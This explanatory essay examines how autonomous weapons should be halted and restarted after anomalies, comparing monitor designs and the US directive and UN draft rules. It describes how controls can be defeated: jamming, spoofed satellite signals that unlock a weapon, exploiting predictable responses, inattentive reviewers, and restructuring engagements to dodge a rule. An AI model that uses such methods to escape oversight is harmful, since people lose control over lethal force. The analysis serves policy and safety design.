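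Even so, the Army didn't eliminate the danger at once. The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. The operators also hadn't been fully independent of one another, since they shared training and a habit of trusting the system. Reviewers who all see the same misleading video, or who all follow one officer's order to release the fleet, are closer to the table's right-hand column than its left.

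Engineers can give monitors some of the same ability to contain errors. Different drones could carry monitors with different sensors or designs, and a limit on each drone's shots would cap the damage it could do. A central computer could also halt the whole fleet when something looks wrong. Stock exchanges use similar circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast. US regulators pursued them after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to a fall of nearly 10% in the Dow Jones index within minutes.

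A circuit breaker works because a computer can measure a falling price. A central monitor can't directly measure attacks on the wrong vehicles, so it would have to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusually high rate of attacks. That might catch a fleet that suddenly attacked 50 buses in ten minutes, but perhaps not one that attacked two a day. A monitor can therefore limit repeated errors that produce a measurable pattern, but somebody still has to discover the others.

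### Provoked halts and jammed links

Scharre also points out that a stock exchange can stop trading for everyone, whereas nobody can pause a war for both sides. A military that halts its own weapons leaves the enemy free to continue, which gives the enemy a reason to cause halts deliberately.

Decoys, smoke or false satellite signals could trigger either design, but a human halt would usually prolong the disruption. Suppose an enemy jams the 200 drones for one second. If each drone's fallback holds control for another five seconds and then returns it automatically, the fleet loses 20 minutes of flying time in total. If each drone instead has to wait for one of ten people to review it, and each review takes three minutes, the average drone is out of action for 31.5 minutes and the fleet loses 105 hours. By repeating the one-second burst every hour, the enemy could then keep the average drone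 out of action slightly more than half the time.

Commanders facing such losses would be tempted to shorten the reviews or make the monitor less sensitive. An enemy could also send so many harmless anomalies that reviewers start approving them by reflex. The automatic design can be exploited too, because an enemy who learned what made the drones resume could create those conditions while the real problem remained. Scharre calls exploiting a machine's predictable responses "behavioral hacking." He argues that people resist some of these tricks because they can ignore an order that makes no sense, such as one to attack their own side.

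If a weapon has stopped and is waiting for an operator's permission to resume, jamming the link between them keeps it stopped. The weapon is then useless, but the people below are safe from it. If the weapon is still attacking when the operator notices a mistake, jamming blocks the order to stop. An onboard monitor doesn't need the link, so it can still stop the weapon if it can detect the mistake.

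Designers also have to decide what a halted weapon does when no answer comes. Several driverless taxi companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. If a weapon instead resumed its attack after, for example, five minutes without an answer, any five-minute loss of contact would have the same effect as permission to fire. To keep the decision with a person, the weapon must stay halted until someone answers, or end its mission.

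Some weapons, such as the Russian drones found in Ukraine, have no communications link that could be jammed, so if they halted in flight, nobody could tell them to continue. A reusable drone without a link could fly home and wait on the ground for a decision, but a one-way drone could only abandon its attack and come down somewhere, with the same risks as any other abort.

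## Can the two be combined, and what do current rules allow?

After a drone switches to its fallback controller, it can return to its main controller automatically or stay on the fallback until a person releases it. A designer can choose separately for the drone's flight and its weapon, so automatic reversion and a human halt can be combined in several ways.

### Latches and chatter

Unlatched reversion, which ends as soon as the machine is back in a safe state, works well when the machine can leave the danger behind, as an F-16 does when it climbs away from the ground. It works badly when a sensor keeps cutting out.

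Suppose a jammer blocks a drone's satellite navigation for ten seconds out of every twenty, and the drone locks its weapon and reverts whenever the signal is missing. An unlatched drone would revert and recover 180 times an hour. Such chatter can wear out motors, but here it would also give the network an unlocked weapon for ten seconds at a time, which might be long enough to finish an attack.

With a latched system, a single bad reading can lock the weapon, while unlocking it might take 30 seconds of unbroken signal. A jammer that left gaps shorter than 30 seconds would then keep the weapon locked for as long as it ran, but one that left gaps of 40 seconds would let the weapon unlock for the last ten seconds of each gap. A timer prevents rapid switching, but it can't establish that the cause of the lock has gone away.

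Latches also reduce the time a weapon is available. If a drone has six brief dropouts an hour, a 30-second latch disables its weapon for about three minutes of that hour. A three-minute human review after each dropout would disable it for 18 minutes, plus any time spent in a queue.

The operator's consent should add to the monitor's checks, not replace them. Otherwise one wrong answer can override a correct stop, as it did with the Waymo car in Austin. Suppose a monitor would catch 40% of wrongful attacks and an operator would independently catch 60%. If a halted weapon can resume only when the monitor's checks pass and the operator consents, 24% of the wrongful attacks would go ahead, compared with 76% if either one were enough.

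By the same arithmetic, it is better to let either the monitor or the operator stop the weapon alone. This causes more false alarms, because either one can halt the weapon by mistake.

### What remotely piloted aircraft do when the link fails

Remotely piloted aircraft already combine an automatic fallback with a way for humans to resume control, because their pilots sometimes lose the radio link. The FAA's glossary for pilots and air traffic controllers describes a lost link as an interruption after which the aircraft performs a "predictable or planned maneuver." Typically, the autopilot detects that commands have stopped arriving and flies a route the crew loaded in advance. The route may include places to circle in case the link returns. The aircraft can also switch its transponder to code 7400, which alerts air traffic controllers to the lost link.

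Here the pilot is the primary controller and the preloaded route is the fallback. The switch to the fallback has to be automatic because nobody can order it once the link is down. When the link returns, the pilot can take command again.

Losing the link also prevents a remotely piloted aircraft from attacking, because it needs the pilot's command to release a weapon. An autonomous drone can still fire when the link is down, so the designer has to add a lock that engages when contact is lost. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons dealt with part of this problem. It barred uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons that lost contact from selecting and attacking targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen.

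The planned maneuver can fail too. In September 2009, operators lost control of an armed US Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. A crewed Air Force aircraft shot it down over a remote area in the north.

### One drone, four designs

Suppose a reusable armed drone is 60 kilometers from its base when jamming cuts off its satellite navigation for 20 minutes. It relies instead on its inertial unit, whose position error could grow by up to a meter per second. (Real units often drift faster as time passes.) The drone's bomb would land 300 meters inside the permitted area. The monitor can verify that the bomb would land inside only for the first five minutes, until the possible error reaches 300 meters.

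A designer could handle the outage in four ways:

- **Fully automatic:** The monitor locks the weapon and makes the drone circle. When the monitor's checks pass, the network regains both flight and weapon.
- **Automatic stop, human release:** The monitor stops the drone in the same way, but the network regains nothing until a person agrees.
- **Human stop:** An operator orders the stop and later releases the drone. In between, it flies a holding pattern that engineers have verified.
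- **Split release:** The monitor stops the drone, and the network regains control of the flight automatically. The weapon stays locked until a person releases it.

| Design | If the radio link is jammed too | If the returning satellite signal is false | If civilians arrive during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Stops and later resumes by itself | May unlock the weapon in the wrong place | Doesn't detect them |
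| Automatic stop, human release | Circles until it must go home | Stays stopped; the reviewer may notice | Stays stopped; the reviewer may notice |
| Human stop | Never receives the order to stop | Attacks unless the operator notices | Attacks unless the operator notices |
| Split release | Flies home with the weapon locked | May fly off course with the weapon locked | Keeps the weapon locked; the reviewer may notice |

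The fully automatic drone stops on time without a link or a reviewer, and it loses little time once the signal returns. Its weakness is the decision to resume. After 20 minutes, its inertial position could be wrong by 1.2 kilometers, so it has to accept any satellite position within 1.2 kilometers of its own estimate. An enemy who sends a false signal then could shift the drone's calculated position by far more than the 300-meter margin. Even a genuine signal doesn't show who is near the target. At the earlier rate of one civilian vehicle every two hours, there is about a 15% chance that at least one has arrived during the outage.

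With automatic stop and human release, someone can look for that vehicle and might also check the drone's position by comparing its video with a map. But the drone keeps drifting off course while it circles and waits. If it has fuel for 90 minutes, needs 33 to get home and keeps 10 in reserve, it can wait 47 minutes. After waiting that long, its position could be wrong by 4.8 kilometers when it reached its base if the satellite signal never returned, compared with 2 kilometers if it had left at once.

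The holding pattern also needs more room. A circle with a radius of 500 meters could drift 2.8 kilometers in 47 minutes, so engineers would have to ensure there was no high ground within 3.3 kilometers of its intended center. A proof would no longer apply if it assumed that satellite navigation was available.

A human operator can stop mistakes that no monitor has a rule for, such as an attack on a bus. Operators are much less suited to catching navigation faults, because their map shows the drone's own estimate of its position, and video of open fields may not reveal an error of 400 meters. The order to stop also has to reach the drone. Designers could make the drone treat a lost link as an order to stop, as remotely piloted aircraft do, but the stop would then be automatic rather than human.

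Split release treats flight and weapon differently because the monitor can usually correct bad flying but cannot recall a bomb. It also reduces the flying time lost to false alarms. In the earlier example, the 200 drones jammed for one second would lose only about 20 minutes of flying time in total, although their weapons would stay locked for 105 hours.

The weapon lock has to be somewhere the network can't control it, such as in a separate circuit. Otherwise a faulty network could unlock the weapon. An enemy could still keep the weapon locked by jamming. Split release also doesn't help with a one-way drone, whose flight is the attack, or with a missile defense that has no time to wait.

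For a reusable drone, split release is the best of the four options, especially if the operator can also order a stop. It protects against the faults that a monitor can measure and leaves the irreversible decision to a person. How much that person adds depends on what information they can see and whether they check it.

### What a person needs to see before releasing a weapon

A reviewer who sees only "navigation restored, resume attack?" can do little more than repeat the monitor's conclusion. To make a separate judgment, they need to know:

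- what stopped the weapon, and which sensor detected it
- whether the cause has gone, based on a source that the same fault could not have affected
- what has changed near the target since someone approved the attack, with the time of the latest image
- exactly what the release will permit, including the targets, the number of shots and the time limit

The last item would have helped the Patriot operator in 2003 who switched a battery to ready without realizing it would fire. The reviewer also needs options other than approval, such as sending the drone home or allowing only surveillance.

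Current rules cover parts of this list. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, also calls for understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias. These provisions could improve a reviewer's decision, but they don't require fresh evidence about the target before a stopped weapon resumes.

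A release adds protection only if the reviewer is more likely to refuse when the target is wrong. Suppose every 1,000 halts include ten wrong targets and 990 harmless cases. An attentive reviewer, like the one in the earlier example, refuses six of the wrong targets and 5% of the harmless cases, about 56 in total. A reviewer who has stopped looking and refuses one case in 20 at random makes a similar number of refusals, 50, but on average catches only one wrong target in every 2,000 halts.

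The two reviewers' refusal rates are 5.6% and 5%, so their commander could not easily use the totals to tell them apart. Test cases with known answers would help. If the commander slipped in 20 simulated halts with wrong targets, the attentive reviewer would refuse about 12 and the inattentive one about one. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure their performance.

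### The "or" in the US directive

Directive 3000.09 requires testing to ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

Because of the "or," a monitor can satisfy this requirement through automatic reversion, without a human. For example, a drone that loses track of its position, locks its weapon and flies away has terminated the engagement.

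It doesn't settle who may permit the next attack. Suppose the drone breaks off its attack on a truck, regains its satellite signal and attacks the same truck ten minutes later. The drone needed an operator's input if this counts as continuing the first engagement, but the sentence doesn't require any if it counts as a new one. A designer could therefore avoid the requirement by having the software end one engagement and start another.

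Another part of the directive limits that loophole by requiring that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The word "appropriate" leaves room for disagreement. A military lawyer could argue that judgment about the original attack doesn't cover an attack resumed after a navigation failure. A commander could reply that they had considered such failures before launch and approved automatic resumption.

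Under this reading, automatic stop with human release and split release both comply easily, because the weapon ends its engagement and an operator approves the next one. Whether the fully automatic design complies depends on how the Pentagon counts engagements and on what the commander approved beforehand. A human stop alone is the hardest to reconcile with the directive, because if the operator doesn't notice the navigation fault, or the link is down, the weapon neither ends the engagement nor gets new input.

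The requirement also applies only when a weapon can't stay within its limits, so it would not stop a network that mistakenly attacks a bus within the permitted area and time.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI leave a similar gap. One principle is that AI systems should be "governable." The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed in 2019 that military AI should allow for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if a system showed unintended behavior. The version the Pentagon adopted in 2020 calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate" such systems, without the words "human or automated."

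The shorter wording doesn't exclude an automatic off switch, though it could suggest that the Pentagon wanted people to control the switch. A monitor that disengages a misbehaving network fits both versions. Neither version covers who may turn the system back on.

The directive may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon had last updated it in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treated the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions. The deadline passed on September 3, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December. A new version could close the gap by specifying when an engagement ends and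 who may authorize the next one.

### Drafting a rule at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted possible elements of an agreement. The group needed consensus, so any one country could block a provision.

The December 2025 draft has an "or" similar to the American one. It calls for states to ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. A weapon that only its operator could shut down would satisfy this, and so would one that could only shut itself down. The first might keep attacking after losing its communications link, while the second might continue an attack that its operator could see was wrong. Changing "and/or" to "and" would require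 both kinds of stop.

The draft also has no rule on restarting a weapon. Its closest provision prohibits a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. A drone that resumed its original mission after an outage would not be changing its parameters, even if the situation on the ground had changed completely.

The draft also calls for limits that would make resumption less dangerous, covering the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously. A monitor can enforce several of these limits. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep such limits in the text, along with the ability to deactivate a weapon and assurances that only a human could change its targets.

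The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to go further. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects can change use, and the paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before a strike.

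That example matters for automatic resumption because a tank will almost certainly still be a military objective after a 20-minute outage, whereas the bus may have become a protected civilian object. The ICRC's restriction would therefore remove many of the cases in which an old approval is most likely to be wrong, but not all of them, because a civilian could walk up to the tank or its crew could surrender.

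The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026, after removing many of the safeguards in the June draft. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, compared the two versions and found that the removed safeguards included the limit on the number of autonomous engagements, the rule against changing a weapon's targets or mission parameters without human action or approval, and a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

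### Human control during an attack, or judgment beforehand

The experts also argued over whether the report should require "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment." The order matters because, in the second phrase, "human" may describe only the judgment. Under that reading, a monitor that switches a drone to its fallback controller could count as the required control, even though no human exercises it.

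According to 한겨레21, Pakistan distinguished "human judgment" from "human control" in 2025. Judgment meant deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control meant the power to act on that judgment, including by starting an attack, stopping one in progress or changing its target. On this view, a person who approves a mission in advance and can't interrupt it has exercised judgment but lacks full control.

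Pakistan and Portugal were among the countries that wanted to keep "human judgment and control." Greece also preferred that wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, could accept the alternative because the text made clear that humans exercised the control.

Turkey took a more permissive view. Shortly before the report's adoption, its delegate said that the text should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorized. Automatically resuming flight would easily fit that interpretation. Automatically resuming an attack might also fit, if the original authorization covered it.

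Israel objected to the rule on anticipating a weapon's effects. According to 한겨레21, the Israeli delegation argued that the laws of war require a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, and that unexpected situations are common in battle. Austria replied that the rule reflected existing law and that no delegation had previously objected to it.

Judgment exercised before launch is hardest to rely on when an anomaly occurs in flight. A commander can assess the expected conditions beforehand, but the weapon has stopped because something unexpected happened. The commander's approval might still hold if they had specifically considered that anomaly, such as a loss of navigation, and set conditions for resuming. The claim that it still holds is much less convincing if nobody foresaw the anomaly.

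The strictest alternative is to require a person to approve every engagement. This would prevent a weapon from automatically resuming an attack, but it would also rule out many autonomous weapons. Even the December 2025 draft, which was stronger than the final report, did not go that far. A limit on the number of autonomous engagements implies that a weapon may carry out at least one without further approval. A rule that requires human release only after an anomaly would fall between these two positions.

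Adding a human release to a weapon would not take it outside the scope of the talks. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the final report's description of a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without its human operator intervening. A drone with a split release still has that capability until something stops it.

The description also covers technological components "operating together" with a weapon. The article argues that legal review could therefore extend to parts of a wider network, such as distant sensors or analysis software. A central computer that halts or releases a fleet of drones might count as such a component. Reviewers would then have to examine the conditions for resuming an attack along with the weapon itself.

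### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 21 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

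The members agreed to spend the next two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but the conference added no rule on who may restart one after an anomaly. Thoni said the next stage should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate. A requirement for human release would belong with the regulations. It might attract wider support than a demand for human approval of every attack, because it would let a weapon operate within its authorized limits until something went wrong.
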